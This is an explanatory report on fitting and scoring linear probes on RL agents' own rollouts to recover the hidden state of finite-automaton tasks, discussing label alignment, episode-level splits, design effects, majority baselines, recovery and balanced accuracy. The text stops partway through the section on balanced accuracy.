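# Linear Probes for an Agent's Hidden State, Fitted on Its Own Rollouts: Fitting, Scoring and the Effect of Skewed Visitation

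## What the probe is meant to find out

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to read some fact out of it. The method became popular for studying networks that process language. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of that work, gives the example of a network that labels the sentiment of a text. A second classifier predicts each word's part of speech from the network's internal activity. If this classifier does well, researchers usually conclude that the network has learned something about parts of speech.

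The same method applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Here the probe is used to look for the task's actual state in the agent's network. An agent that handles a multi-step procedure, such as onboarding a customer or repairing a form, may earn its reward by keeping track of which step the procedure has reached, or by reacting to some cue that happened to go with reward during training. If it relies on the cue, it is likely to fail once the procedure runs longer or the inputs get noisier. The reward record can look the same in both cases, so someone has to look inside the network to tell them apart.

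Earlier work gives some reason to expect that training an agent on reward leads it to represent the state. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) tracked agents with memory as they trained on tasks where the observations leave the true state uncertain. Over training, the agents' memory came to carry more information about the variables that matter for good control and less about irrelevant ones. Performance depended on how well the memory captured the relevant variables.

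By contrast, an August 2026 paper found that better behaviour need not come with more readable state. An exploration bonus, meaning extra reward that pushes an agent to explore, can improve the agent's behaviour. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) used probes and found evidence against the natural explanation that the bonus helps by making the task's hidden variable easier to read from the agent's memory. The evidence is thin, with only two training runs per condition, but it is enough to show why reward and readable state need separate measurements.

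### The vocabulary

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action. In this report, the policy is always a neural network. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, and a *rollout* is an episode produced by letting a policy act in its environment. At each step $t$, the network condenses its inputs so far into a vector, the *policy features* $h_t$, and computes the action from that vector. The *latent state* $q_t$ is the true state of the task at step $t$, which the agent never sees.

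A linear classifier gives every possible state a score. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and answers with the state that scores highest:

$$\hat{q}_t = \arg\max_{q}\,(w_q \cdot h_t + b_q).$$

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights $w_q$ and constants $b_q$ so that its answers match the true states as often as possible. The network stays frozen.

The probe is a deliberately weak classifier. For example, given only the 0s and 1s that have appeared so far in evenly sampled strings, no linear classifier can reliably determine whether the number of 1s is even, because each digit's effect on the answer depends on all the others. So if a linear probe reliably predicts the answer from a network's features on such strings, the network must have done most of the computation.

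Belinkov also points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the network under study. For an agent, that dataset usually consists of the agent's own rollouts, so its behaviour determines what data the probe is fitted and scored on.

### An environment with a known latent state

In most environments nobody can say exactly what the latent state is, or how much reward the best possible agent would earn. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, gets round both problems by building tasks from finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that moves from one to another as it reads symbols. Its full description has five parts:

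- a set of states $Q$;
- an alphabet of symbols $\Sigma$;
- a transition function $\delta$, which gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol;
- a start state $q_0$;
- a set $F$ of accepting states, the ones that count as success.

An episode lasts $T$ steps. At each step one symbol $a_t$ is produced and the automaton moves to state $q_{t+1} = \delta(q_t, a_t)$. The agent chooses the symbol with probability $p_{\text{control}}$, which Allchin normally sets to 0.5. Otherwise the symbol is drawn uniformly at random. The agent sees the symbols, whether it controls the current step, and how much time remains. It receives a reward only at the end, 1 if the final state is accepting and 0 otherwise.

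Since the agent sees every symbol, the latent state is a fixed function of what it has already seen. The agent only has to compute this function and remember the result, whereas the tasks in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* require estimation under uncertainty. This makes the test cleaner but narrower, because success would not show that an agent can handle ambiguity.

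The simplest task is parity. The symbols are 0 and 1, the latent state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent succeeds if the count ends even. A six-step episode might run like this:

| Step | Who picks | Symbol | 1s so far | Latent state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chance | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 2 | agent | 0 | 1 | odd |
| 3 | chance | 1 | 2 | even |
| 4 | chance | 1 | 3 | odd |
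| 5 | agent | 0 | 3 | odd |
| 6 | agent | 1 | 4 | even |

The agent can't see the last two columns. At step 6 the count is odd, so the right move is 1, and an agent that has lost track of the count can only guess. Its choices at steps 2 and 5 don't matter, because it picks the last symbol. If the sixth symbol had been picked at random, the outcome would have been 50/50 whatever the agent did before.

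### The best achievable score

Perfect play on parity therefore succeeds with certainty when the last step belongs to the agent and half the time when it does not. With control at 0.5 that comes to 0.75. For other automata the answer takes more work, but a short recursion delivers it exactly. Let $V(q,r)$ be the probability of ending in an accepting state when the automaton is in state $q$, $r$ steps remain, and the agent chooses optimally on the steps it controls. With no steps left the matter is settled:

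$$V(q,0) = 1 \text{ if } q \in F, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With $r$ steps left, the value depends on who picks the next symbol. If the agent does, it moves to the best successor, which is worth

$$B(q,r) = \max_{a \in \Sigma} V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1).$$

If chance does, the position is worth the average over the successors:

$$M(q,r) = \frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{a \in \Sigma} V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1).$$

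Weighting the two by how likely each case is gives the value of the position:

$$V(q,r) = p_{\text{control}}\,B(q,r) + (1-p_{\text{control}})\,M(q,r).$$

Working backwards from $r=0$ gives $V(q_0,T)$, the highest success rate any policy could reach on the task. Allchin calls this computation the oracle.

The task mod_3 shows the recursion at work. Its symbols are again 0 and 1, and the agent succeeds if the whole string, as a binary number, is divisible by 3. Appending a digit $a$ doubles the number and adds $a$, so the remainder moves from $q$ to $2q + a$, modulo 3. The first few rounds give these values:

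| Steps left | Remainder 0 | Remainder 1 | Remainder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

With one step left, an agent at remainder 2 cannot succeed, because neither digit leads to remainder 0. A good agent has to try to avoid remainder 2 one step earlier, so it needs to know the remainder before the last move. Parity requires no such planning. Over long episodes, the best achievable rate on mod_3 settles at about 0.69.

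*Oracle-normalised reward* is the agent's success rate divided by $V(q_0,T)$, so 1.0 means optimal play. Random play succeeds half the time on parity, which gives a normalised reward of 0.5/0.75 = 0.67, and about a third of the time on mod_3, which gives 0.48. An agent that scores 0.67 has therefore learned nothing useful if the task is parity, but has made real progress if it is mod_3. Scores can be compared across episode lengths within one task, but a comparison between tasks has to account for each task's random-play score.

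Allchin also uses the oracle to exclude tasks on which a good agent earns no more reward than a random one. One excluded candidate required a string containing 0010, and random play does as well as the best policy there.

### The tasks and the random automata

Allchin works with 15 curated tasks. The following ones come up again:

| Task | States | Symbols | The agent succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|
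| parity | 2 | 2 | the number of 1s is even |
| mod_k (k = 3, 5, 7, 9, 11) | k | 2 | the binary number is divisible by k |
| ends_with_101 | 4 | 2 | the string ends with 101 |
| ends_with_1000 | 5 | 2 | the string ends with 1000 |
| mined_ean | 20 | 10 | the EAN checksum is valid |

These tasks require different kinds of memory. In ends_with_101, the latent state records how much of the pattern the latest symbols have matched, and the last three symbols are enough to determine it. In parity and mod_k (for the odd values of k in the table), the state depends on every symbol since the start, and the error from missing one can persist indefinitely. The number of states is a poor guide to this difference, since parity has only two.

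The last task is a real-world one based on EAN, the numbering system behind retail barcodes. The final digit of an EAN number is a check on the others. Allchin implemented the checksum rule, labelled sample strings with it, and reconstructed the automaton from them with a standard learning algorithm.

Fifteen hand-picked tasks could easily make a hypothesis look better than it is, so Allchin also generated 153 random automata, each with 3 to 7 states and 2 or 3 symbols. The first batch had 33 automata and the second, from a separate random seed, had 120. All of them passed the oracle's filter.

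The sample is not an even draw from all possible automata. Allchin wanted enough *permutation automata*, in which no input symbol sends two different states to the same next state, and in particular enough of those with low control leverage. Control leverage measures how much partial control is worth:

$$L = \frac{V_{\text{opt}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{full}} - V_{\text{random}}},$$

where $V_{\text{opt}}$ is the best success rate under partial control, $V_{\text{random}}$ the rate of random play, and $V_{\text{full}}$ the rate when the agent picks every symbol. On parity this is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.5. Permutation automata with low leverage make up only about 1% of random automata that pass the filter, so an even draw would have needed thousands of machines to find a useful number. The final set holds 103 permutation automata, 65 of them with low leverage, and 50 others. Any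 percentage over all 153 describes this mixture, and says little about how often something happens among automata in general.

Allchin also did not reduce the machines to their smallest equivalent form. In 26 of them, some states cannot be reached from the start state and so never appear in a rollout. Ten contain reachable states that differ only in name, because no continuation would distinguish them.

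Every agent in this sample uses a GRU (gated recurrent unit) with a memory vector of 128 numbers, which it updates after reading each symbol. Allchin trained the agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which changes the policy in small, bounded steps. Each training run covers about 384,000 episodes of 4 to 32 symbols. Allchin did five runs for each automaton, each from a different random starting point (seed), because results vary a good deal between runs.

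### The standing of the study

All of this comes from one preprint by one independent researcher, who posted it in July 2026 and has since revised it. An earlier version trained the 120 added automata on three seeds each. The current one uses five, which changed the category of a few automata, so figures quoted from the July text may not match the latest version. Allchin has released the code and the transition tables of all 153 automata, which makes the work easier to check than most. He also discloses that AI models helped write the code, draft the text, refine the hypotheses and formulate the proofs, and says he verified the results himself. Anyone can check the environment and the oracle by redoing the arithmetic above by hand, but the training results would benefit from replication by someone else.

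### What "recovered" means

When Allchin writes that an agent recovers the state, he means only that a linear classifier can read $q_t$ from the policy features. This does not imply that the policy uses the state. Belinkov points out that the network and the probe are trained separately, so the probe's success shows only that the features contain the information. If a linear probe fails, the features may still hold the state in a form that a more flexible classifier could read.

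Fitting a probe on an agent's rollouts adds another complication, which does not arise with a fixed collection of texts. If the agent keeps the automaton in one or two states for most of an episode, $q_t$ is easy to guess, and a probe fitted on those rollouts can score well even if the network has computed very little.

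## Collecting the rollouts and fitting the classifier

An on-policy probe is one that a researcher fits and tests on rollouts of the agent under study. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network's weights) by a rule set in advance, and freeze it.
2. Let the policy play fresh episodes.
3. At every step, store the features $h_t$ from which the policy computes its action, together with $q_t$, the state before that action takes effect.
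4. Divide the episodes into a fitting set and a held-out set.
5. Fit the classifier on the fitting set.
6. Score it on the held-out set.

Allchin probes the final checkpoint of each training run, whatever its reward. He plays between 60 and 150 fresh episodes at each of three lengths (16, 32 and 64 symbols), fits the probe on 70% of the episodes and holds out the other 30%. With 60 episodes per length, the total is 180 episodes and 6,720 steps, of which about 54 episodes and 2,016 steps are held out.

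The episodes have to be fresh because the network kept changing during training, so the features and behaviour recorded then come from many different versions of it.

The choice of episode lengths also affects the result. Allchin's agents trained on episodes of at most 32 symbols, so the second half of every 64-symbol episode is beyond the training length. Those steps make up 32 of every 112, or 29% of the data. A score pooled over all three lengths therefore mixes the ability to track the state within the training length with the ability to keep tracking it beyond that length. Scoring each length separately would distinguish the two.

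### Pairing features with the right state

Step 3 is easy to get wrong by one position. In the six-step parity episode shown earlier, the last row lists the state after the sixth symbol, which is even. The count was odd when the agent chose that symbol, so the correct label for the features from that moment is "odd".

Suppose an agent tracks parity perfectly and, whenever it has control, picks the symbol that makes the count even. The agent picks half the symbols, and the other half are random and leave the count even half the time. After the first step, the state before each action is therefore even in 75% of cases. If the features are paired with the right states, a probe on this agent can reach 100% accuracy, compared with 75% for always answering "even".

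If we pair the same features with the state *after* the action, the label is always "even" on the agent's own steps. On the chance steps, it depends on a coin flip that has not happened yet, so no feature can contain it. The best possible probe therefore scores 75%, the same as always answering "even", and a network that tracks the state perfectly looks like one that holds no state at all.

In other tasks, the same mistake can raise the score. The features contain whatever the policy needs to pick its action, and that action helps determine the next state. A probe whose labels are one step late can therefore score higher by decoding the agent's next action from the features.

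A shift in the other direction causes a different problem. On parity, the previous state is the XOR of the current state and the latest symbol, which a linear classifier can't compute if the features encode the two separately.

A high score does not rule out misalignment either. If the task sets a bit once and holds it for the rest of the episode, shifting the labels by one step changes very few of them. It is safer to check the labels directly by running the stored symbols through $\delta$ again and confirming that the first stored state is $q_0$ and that each later one matches the recomputed state.

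### The classifier

The usual choice is multinomial logistic regression. It takes the linear scores from the previous section, $s_q = w_q \cdot h_t + b_q$, and uses the softmax function to turn them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(q \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{s_q}}{\sum_{q'} e^{s_{q'}}}.$$

For example, scores of 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1 for the five states of mod_5 become probabilities of 0.59, 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.03.

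Fitting means finding the weights and constants that minimise a loss over the $N$ steps in the fitting set:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(q_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \sum_q \lVert w_q \rVert^2.$$

The first term is small when the probe gives the true state a high probability. In the example, it is 0.52 if the first state is the true one and 3.52 if the last one is. A probe that gave all five states equal probability would score 1.61 on every step.

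The second term, the penalty, grows with the size of the weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of the sample. The researcher sets its strength, $\lambda$. The penalty also depends on the scale of the features, since that affects the size of the weights, so it makes sense to rescale each feature to a common spread before fitting, using only the fitting set to compute the scale.

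A computer minimises the loss by repeatedly adjusting the weights against its slope. Leaving the penalty aside, the slope for state $q$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_q} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(p(q \mid h_i) - \mathbf{1}[q_i = q]\big)\,h_i,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[q_i = q]$ is 1 if the true state is $q$ and 0 otherwise. Steps that the probe already gets right with confidence contribute almost nothing, and confident mistakes contribute most. The loss has no false valleys in which the procedure could get stuck, so different starting points should lead to practically the same probe.

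With 128 features and 5 states, the probe has 5 × 128 = 640 weights and 5 constants, for a total of 645 parameters. Only 516 of them are free, because adding the same amount to every state's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Allchin's smallest fitting set has about 4,700 steps to fit them. mined_ean has 20 states, so its probe has 2,580 parameters, and the penalty could matter much more there.

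Allchin's paper does not report a penalty or any class weighting, which makes errors on rare states count for more. The paper mentions released code but gives no address for it, and two web searches did not find a copy, so these settings remain unknown. A penalty may have been applied anyway, because common statistical software includes one by default. Anyone repeating the study would have to try several values and check that the results hold.

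Three studies of game-playing provide a comparison:

- Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, built a benchmark from 22 Atari video games. Their probes read facts such as the position of a ball from networks that encode the screen image. The true values come from the console's memory.
- Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.
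- Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied an agent of the same type on harder levels.

The Sokoban probes predict what the agent will do later. For each square of the board, one probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never". The problems of fitting are the same, although a future push is not a latent state in the sense used here. Aligning the labels needs even more care, because a researcher can only work them out after the episode ends, and a label taken one step late would miss the push the agent is about to make.

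| Study | Features per probe | Possible answers | Weights | Fitting data | Limit on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allchin, on mod_5 | 128 | 5 | 640 | 126 to 315 episodes | not stated |
| Anand and colleagues | 256 | 256 | 65,536 | 35,000 frames | early stopping |
| Bush and colleagues | 32 | 5 | 160 | 3,000 episodes | few weights |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | 192 | 5 | 960 | steps from hard levels | penalty |

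The Atari probes have more weights than examples, so they could easily memorise the fitting set. Anand and colleagues guard against this by stopping the fitting when the loss on 5,000 validation frames no longer improves. These frames are separate from the 10,000 they use for the final test.

Taufeeque and colleagues penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. They try a range of penalties and keep the one that scores best on validation data. Both methods need validation data separate from the fitting and test sets, because choosing the penalty with the best test score would make that score too high.

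### Why use such a weak reader?

A more flexible classifier would often score higher, but on these tasks the higher score would be hard to interpret. Suppose an agent's network stored the last 16 symbols without processing them. On a 16-symbol parity episode, a strong enough classifier could count the stored 1s itself and predict the state perfectly, so its score would show only that the network remembers the symbols.

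A second reason is that, in most such networks, the policy's last layer computes the action scores as a linear function of $h_t$. That layer could therefore directly use whatever a linear probe can read.

Allchin checked how often his linear probe might have missed a state that the network encodes nonlinearly. In 106 of his 153 random automata, the probe's accuracy was less than halfway between that of always guessing the most common state and 100%. He then replaced the probe with a small neural network with one hidden layer, and accuracy stayed below that halfway point in 103 of the 106. For these agents, using a linear probe instead of a nonlinear one made little difference to the classification.

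Bush and colleagues tried linear probes of different sizes. Their basic probe reads the features at a single square, and a larger one, with 1,440 weights, reads a block of nine squares. The larger probe did only slightly better, so most of the information it could read about a square was already in that square's features.

### Splitting by episode

A held-out score should show how the probe does on data it has not seen, and steps from episodes used in fitting are a poor test of this. A recurrent network carries most of its memory over from one step to the next, so $h_t$ and $h_{t+1}$ are often nearly identical, and their labels are often related too. If a researcher shuffles all the steps and holds out 30% at random, almost every held-out step will have a close neighbour in the fitting set.

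In an extreme case, a probe can score close to 100% with a split by step and only at chance with a split by episode. Suppose a task has two states, the first symbol settles the state for the rest of the episode, and the features carry some trace that differs between episodes but is unrelated to the state. A linear classifier with 128 weights and a constant can separate 129 points in general position under any labelling, and 180 randomly labelled points almost every time. It can therefore memorise the right answer for each of 180 episodes. These answers also work for the held-out steps in a split by step, which come from the same episodes, but they don't help with the new episodes held out in a split by episode.

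Allchin measured this leak on his own data, because an earlier analysis had split by step. Switching to a split by episode changed individual scores by at most 0.02 and changed the category of 2 of the 153 automata. The leak was probably small because the state keeps changing in most of these tasks, so recognising the episode does not reveal the state. It could be larger in a task where the state changes slowly.

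Sokoban is such a task, because the label for a square stays the same until the agent acts there, which may be dozens of steps later, and the walls never move. Bush and colleagues fitted their probes on levels from the agent's training set and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. This is stricter than a split by episode, because neither the probe nor the agent has seen the test levels before. If the score had dropped, however, it would have been unclear whether the probe or the agent had failed to generalize.

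Taufeeque and colleagues used levels that were new to the agent, but chose their penalty on a validation set made up of 20% of the time steps. Steps from the same level can therefore appear in both the training and validation sets, which favours a penalty that is too weak. The harm is probably slight with 960 weights and a pool of about 3,400 hard levels, but it could be larger for some of their other probes, which read 6,400 numbers from the whole board. They also left out the first five steps of every episode, because the agent is still forming its plan then. Their scores therefore apply to the agent once it has settled on a plan, and would probably be lower if those steps were included.

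Splitting by episode still leaves some repetition between the fitting and test sets. Two episodes that begin with the same symbols, and give the agent control at the same steps, produce identical features until they diverge. With two symbols, this will happen often in the first two or three steps. Anand and colleagues removed duplicates between their fitting and test frames. Removing exact repeats would not be enough on its own, because consecutive video game frames may differ by a few pixels and still have almost the same labels.

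They also dropped every variable with an entropy below 0.6. Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is, and a variable that rarely changes is easy to guess. If entropy is measured in bits, a two-valued variable falls below 0.6 when its more common value fills more than about 85% of the frames. The parity variable would pass this filter for the agent that keeps the count even 75% of the time. A benchmark with hundreds of variables is still usable after losing a few, but an automaton task has only one latent state, so filtering it out would eliminate the whole task.

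### How precise is the score?

Suppose the probe labels 70% of the 2,016 held-out steps correctly. If the steps were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{2016}} = 0.010.$$

Errors within a rollout aren't independent. If a network loses count on a parity task, it usually stays wrong until it makes another mistake, so errors come in runs. The runs should be shorter in ends_with_101, where three symbols are enough to restore the state.

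Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from each household. Their standard correction is the design effect,

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of steps per episode and $\rho$ is the correlation between the probe's being right at one step and at another step of the same episode. The true standard error is the simple one multiplied by $\sqrt{D}$. Allchin's episodes average about 37 steps. He does not report $\rho$, so the following table tries several values:

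| Assumed $\rho$ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent steps | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,016 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 716 | 0.017 |
| 0.2 | 8.3 | 244 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 19.2 | 105 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 37.3 | 54 | 0.062 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the 95% interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.64 to 0.76, instead of 0.68 to 0.72. The formula assumes all episodes have the same length, but Allchin's vary, and the long ones contribute more steps, which raises the standard error further, to about 0.033. With 150 episodes per length, the standard error would fall to about 0.021.

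The bootstrap avoids guessing $\rho$. Each repetition draws 54 episodes at random with replacement from the 54 held-out episodes, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the accuracy over all their steps. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the standard deviation of these accuracies estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them gives an interval. Drawing whole episodes is essential, because drawing single steps would again treat steps within an episode as independent.

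Taufeeque and colleagues report a score of 86.4 ± 0.1 for their main probe, on a scale from 0 to 100, using 1,000 bootstrap resamples. In the table that gives this score, they do not specify whether they resampled steps or levels. If they resampled steps, the margin is too narrow.

Because probe scores have sampling error, a researcher has to choose the checkpoint before seeing them. If a researcher probes ten equally good checkpoints, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.029, and reports the best score, that score will on average be about 0.045 too high.

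These calculations estimate how much the score would change if the same trained agent played different episodes. They don't cover the variation between agents trained from different random starting points, which can be far larger. In one set of three training runs on mod_5, Allchin's probes beat the constant guess by 0.17 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16 between runs. He calculates that standard deviation by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs, which understates the spread when there are only three. With the usual correction, which divides by one less than the number of runs, the standard error of the average is about 0.11.

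Playing more episodes with each of those three agents would hardly narrow that margin. Narrowing it would require more training runs, which take much more compute than rollouts. Allchin's margins measure the spread between training runs, so they are evidence of what this training method tends to produce. Bush and colleagues fitted each probe five times from different starting points, but on a single agent. Since the fitting problem has essentially one solution, five fits on the same data should agree closely, and their agreement is not evidence of how a second agent would turn out.

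## Scoring the probe: the gap over the most frequent state, and balanced accuracy

A probe that labels 75% of held-out steps correctly may be using a lot of information from the features or none. That accuracy would usually be a strong result on mod_11, where the state takes eleven values. But on parity, a probe that always answers "even" can also reach 75% if the agent makes the count even whenever it has control.

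Carrillo, Brodersen and Castellanos (2014), in *Probabilistic performance evaluation for multiclass classification using the posterior balanced accuracy*, illustrate the problem with a kitchen robot that must distinguish mugs, sinks and bottles of washing-up liquid. One example classifier mislabels most items in two of the three classes, yet its overall accuracy is close to that of a competing classifier. They conclude that accuracy can be interpreted only against a baseline that depends on the dataset. For a probe on an agent's rollouts, that baseline depends on the agent's behaviour.

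### Majority baseline, gap and recovery

The *majority baseline*, written maj, is the accuracy of always answering with the most frequent state. The *gap* is the probe's held-out accuracy minus this baseline:

$$\text{gap} = \text{acc} - \text{maj}.$$

*Recovery* divides the gap by the room above the baseline:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{acc}-\text{maj}}{1-\text{maj}} = 1 - \frac{1-\text{acc}}{1-\text{maj}}.$$

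The form on the right is easier to interpret because 1 − acc is the probe's error rate and 1 − maj is the error rate of the constant guess. A recovery of 0.5 means the probe makes half as many mistakes as the constant guess. A perfect probe has a recovery of 1, and a probe that does worse than the constant guess has a negative recovery.

Under these definitions, the most frequent state can be taken from either the fitting set or the held-out set. Anand and colleagues take it from the fitting set and then score the constant guess like any other classifier. Allchin does not specify which set he uses.

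Suppose state X fills 41% of the fitting steps and state Y 39%, but in the held-out set X has 38% and Y has 42%. Choosing the most frequent state from the fitting set gives a maj of 0.38, and choosing it from the held-out set gives 0.42, so the same probe's gap differs by 0.04. Using the fitting set is fairer, because the probe is also fitted without the held-out steps. The choice rarely matters if one state is much more frequent than the others.

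In either case, the percentage has to come from the same held-out steps as the probe's accuracy. Each training run also needs its own maj, because agents from different seeds behave differently.

### A good agent shrinks the scale

Since accuracy cannot exceed 1, the largest possible gap is 1 − maj. With $K$ states, maj is at least $1/K$, so the gap is at most 0.5 on parity and 0.91 on mod_11. An agent that is good at steering into one state raises maj, which reduces the largest possible gap. When maj is 0.75, a perfect probe has a gap of +0.25.

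This probably explains an odd pair of numbers in Allchin's parity results. To measure *supervised capacity*, he trained the same GRU architecture directly to predict the state on random play, and reports a gap of about +0.46. He also trained agents with an extra loss that teaches the network the true state while it learns to play, which he calls privileged because it needs labels that a deployed agent would not have. On these agents' own rollouts, the probe's gap was only +0.28. It looks as if a network trained with the true state throughout still lost about 40% of what it could have represented.

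The baselines offer a simpler explanation. The count is even before the first symbol, and on random play it is even half the time after that. Allchin's training episodes average 18 symbols, so maj at those lengths is about 0.53 and a perfect reader's gap is about +0.47. The same arithmetic gives +0.60 for mod_3, which is also about the supervised capacity Allchin reports there. Both ceilings therefore look like the scores of a perfect or nearly perfect reader on random play.

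The largest possible gap is smaller on the agent's own play. An agent that makes the count even at every opportunity has a maj of about 0.76 at the lengths Allchin uses for probing, so a perfect probe would have a gap of +0.24. The observed gap of +0.28 is slightly higher, which is possible because only the agent's last move affects its reward on parity, and it can miss earlier chances to make the count even without losing reward. If it made the count even on about 92% of its own steps, maj would be 0.72 and a perfect probe's gap would be +0.28.

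This explanation is an inference, because Allchin does not give maj for these runs and other combinations of maj and accuracy would also produce a gap of +0.28. For example, the agent could keep the count even on 55% of steps while the probe reaches an accuracy of 0.83, a recovery of only 0.62. From the gap alone, we know only that maj was at most 0.72 and recovery at least 0.56. Publishing maj next to the gap would settle the question.

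The same caution applies to Allchin's remark that state recovery under ordinary PPO training is well below the supervised ceiling. In that comparison, PPO's gap on parity was +0.13 or +0.20, depending on how the training assigned credit for the final reward to earlier steps. The agents' steering may explain some of the distance to +0.46, but probably not all of it. A perfect probe would have a gap of +0.13 only if maj were 0.87, and no agent that controls half the steps can keep the count at an even number that often.

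Sometimes the structure of the task is enough to interpret a small gap. On mined_ean, the barcode task, the probe's gap was +0.03, which could mean either that the probe recovered little or that it was perfect but the agent almost never left one state. The barcode rule multiplies the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and requires a total divisible by 10, and the automaton's 20 states match ten remainders times two positions in that alternation. If that is what the states represent, every random digit makes all ten remainders equally likely, so an agent that controls half the steps cannot keep the automaton in any one state for more than about 29% of steps. The gap of +0.03 then corresponds to a recovery of at most about 0.04, so the probe recovered almost nothing.

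### Comparing two agents

Allchin often divides one agent's gap by another's. In his study of the mod_k tasks, he divides the gap of an agent trained only on reward by the gap of one that also received the privileged loss, and treats the ratio as the fraction of the state that the agent learned from reward alone. The gaps in the third column below are calculated from his ratios.

| k | Gap, reward only | Gap, with privileged loss | Ratio | Normalised reward, reward only |
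|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.26 | +0.31 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 3 | +0.36 | +0.36 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 5 | +0.24 | +0.46 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 7 | +0.30 | +0.49 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 9 | +0.33 | +0.60 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 11 | +0.19 | +0.61 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The raw gaps in the second column would suggest that the agent on mod_9 tracks the state almost as well as the one on mod_3. Dividing by the privileged agent's gap corrects for the larger number of states. It does not correct for differences in behaviour, because the two agents play their own episodes and each has its own maj. The ratio is really a product:

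$$\frac{\text{gap}_1}{\text{gap}_2} = \frac{\text{recovery}_1}{\text{recovery}_2} \times \frac{1-\text{maj}_1}{1-\text{maj}_2}.$$

Only the first factor is about how well the probe reads the state.

The task with k = 2 shows how misleading the second factor can be. The agent succeeds if the last symbol is 0, and the latent state is the latest symbol, which the agent has just seen. A network trained on reward is unlikely to represent 17% less of this symbol than one trained with the state labels. More likely, the probe reads the symbol almost perfectly from both networks, and the agent trained on reward chooses 0 more often. A maj of 0.74 for that agent and 0.69 for the other would produce the ratio of 0.83. Both agents would earn the same reward, because only the final symbol counts.

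A ratio can also exceed 1. In another experiment, Allchin gave agents extra reward during training for moving to states from which success was more likely. These agents' gap on parity was +0.30, against +0.28 for the agents taught the state. Apart from sampling error, the obvious explanation is that the agents given extra reward spent their steps more evenly over the two states.

This probably doesn't undermine the trend in the table. For larger k, the agents trained only on reward play much worse than the privileged ones. If they also steer less, they have a lower maj and more room for a gap, which makes the ratio too high. The true decline in recovery would then be steeper than the table suggests. But an agent can play badly by getting stuck as well as by wandering, so this argument is weaker evidence than a column of recoveries would be. Allchin also gives a recovery of 0.48 for the agents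 trained only on reward on mod_5, close to the ratio of 0.52.

### Recovery is noisy when one state dominates

Recovery puts agents with different baselines on a common scale, but it becomes unreliable as maj approaches 1. If we treat maj as fixed, the standard error of recovery is the standard error of the accuracy divided by 1 − maj. The table shows the effect on a probe whose true recovery is 0.5. It assumes 2,016 held-out steps with a within-episode correlation of 0.2, which are equivalent to 244 independent steps.

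| maj | Accuracy | Standard error of accuracy | Standard error of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.028 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.021 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.950 | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| 0.98 | 0.990 | 0.006 | 0.32 |

Further down the table, accuracy is estimated more precisely but recovery less precisely. At a maj of 0.95, a 95% interval for recovery runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, which is too wide to be useful. It is this wide because only about 100 of the 2,016 steps fall outside the dominant state, and those steps may come from a handful of episodes.

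maj has sampling error of its own, and it moves together with the accuracy because both come from the same steps. The episode bootstrap can handle this if each repetition recomputes both numbers. When maj is very high, it is better to report the counts behind the recovery, or to play more episodes until the other states have occurred often enough.

Averaging over training runs does not solve the problem. Suppose four runs have a recovery of 0.6, and in a fifth the agent is in one state for 98% of steps. If the probe's accuracy in that run is 0.97, one percentage point below always guessing the most frequent state, its recovery is −0.5. Including that run lowers the average from 0.6 to 0.38.

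### Balanced accuracy

A different approach is to score each state separately. The *recall* of a state is the share of its steps that the probe labels correctly. *Balanced accuracy* is the average recall over the states:

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{q=1}^{K}\frac{c_q}{n_q},$$

where $n_q$ is the number of held-out steps in state $q$ and $c_q$ is how many of them the probe gets right. A primary source for the measure is *The balanced accuracy and its posterior distribution* (2010), a paper from a pattern-recognition conference. Carrillo and colleagues later extended its treatment of uncertainty from two classes to any number.

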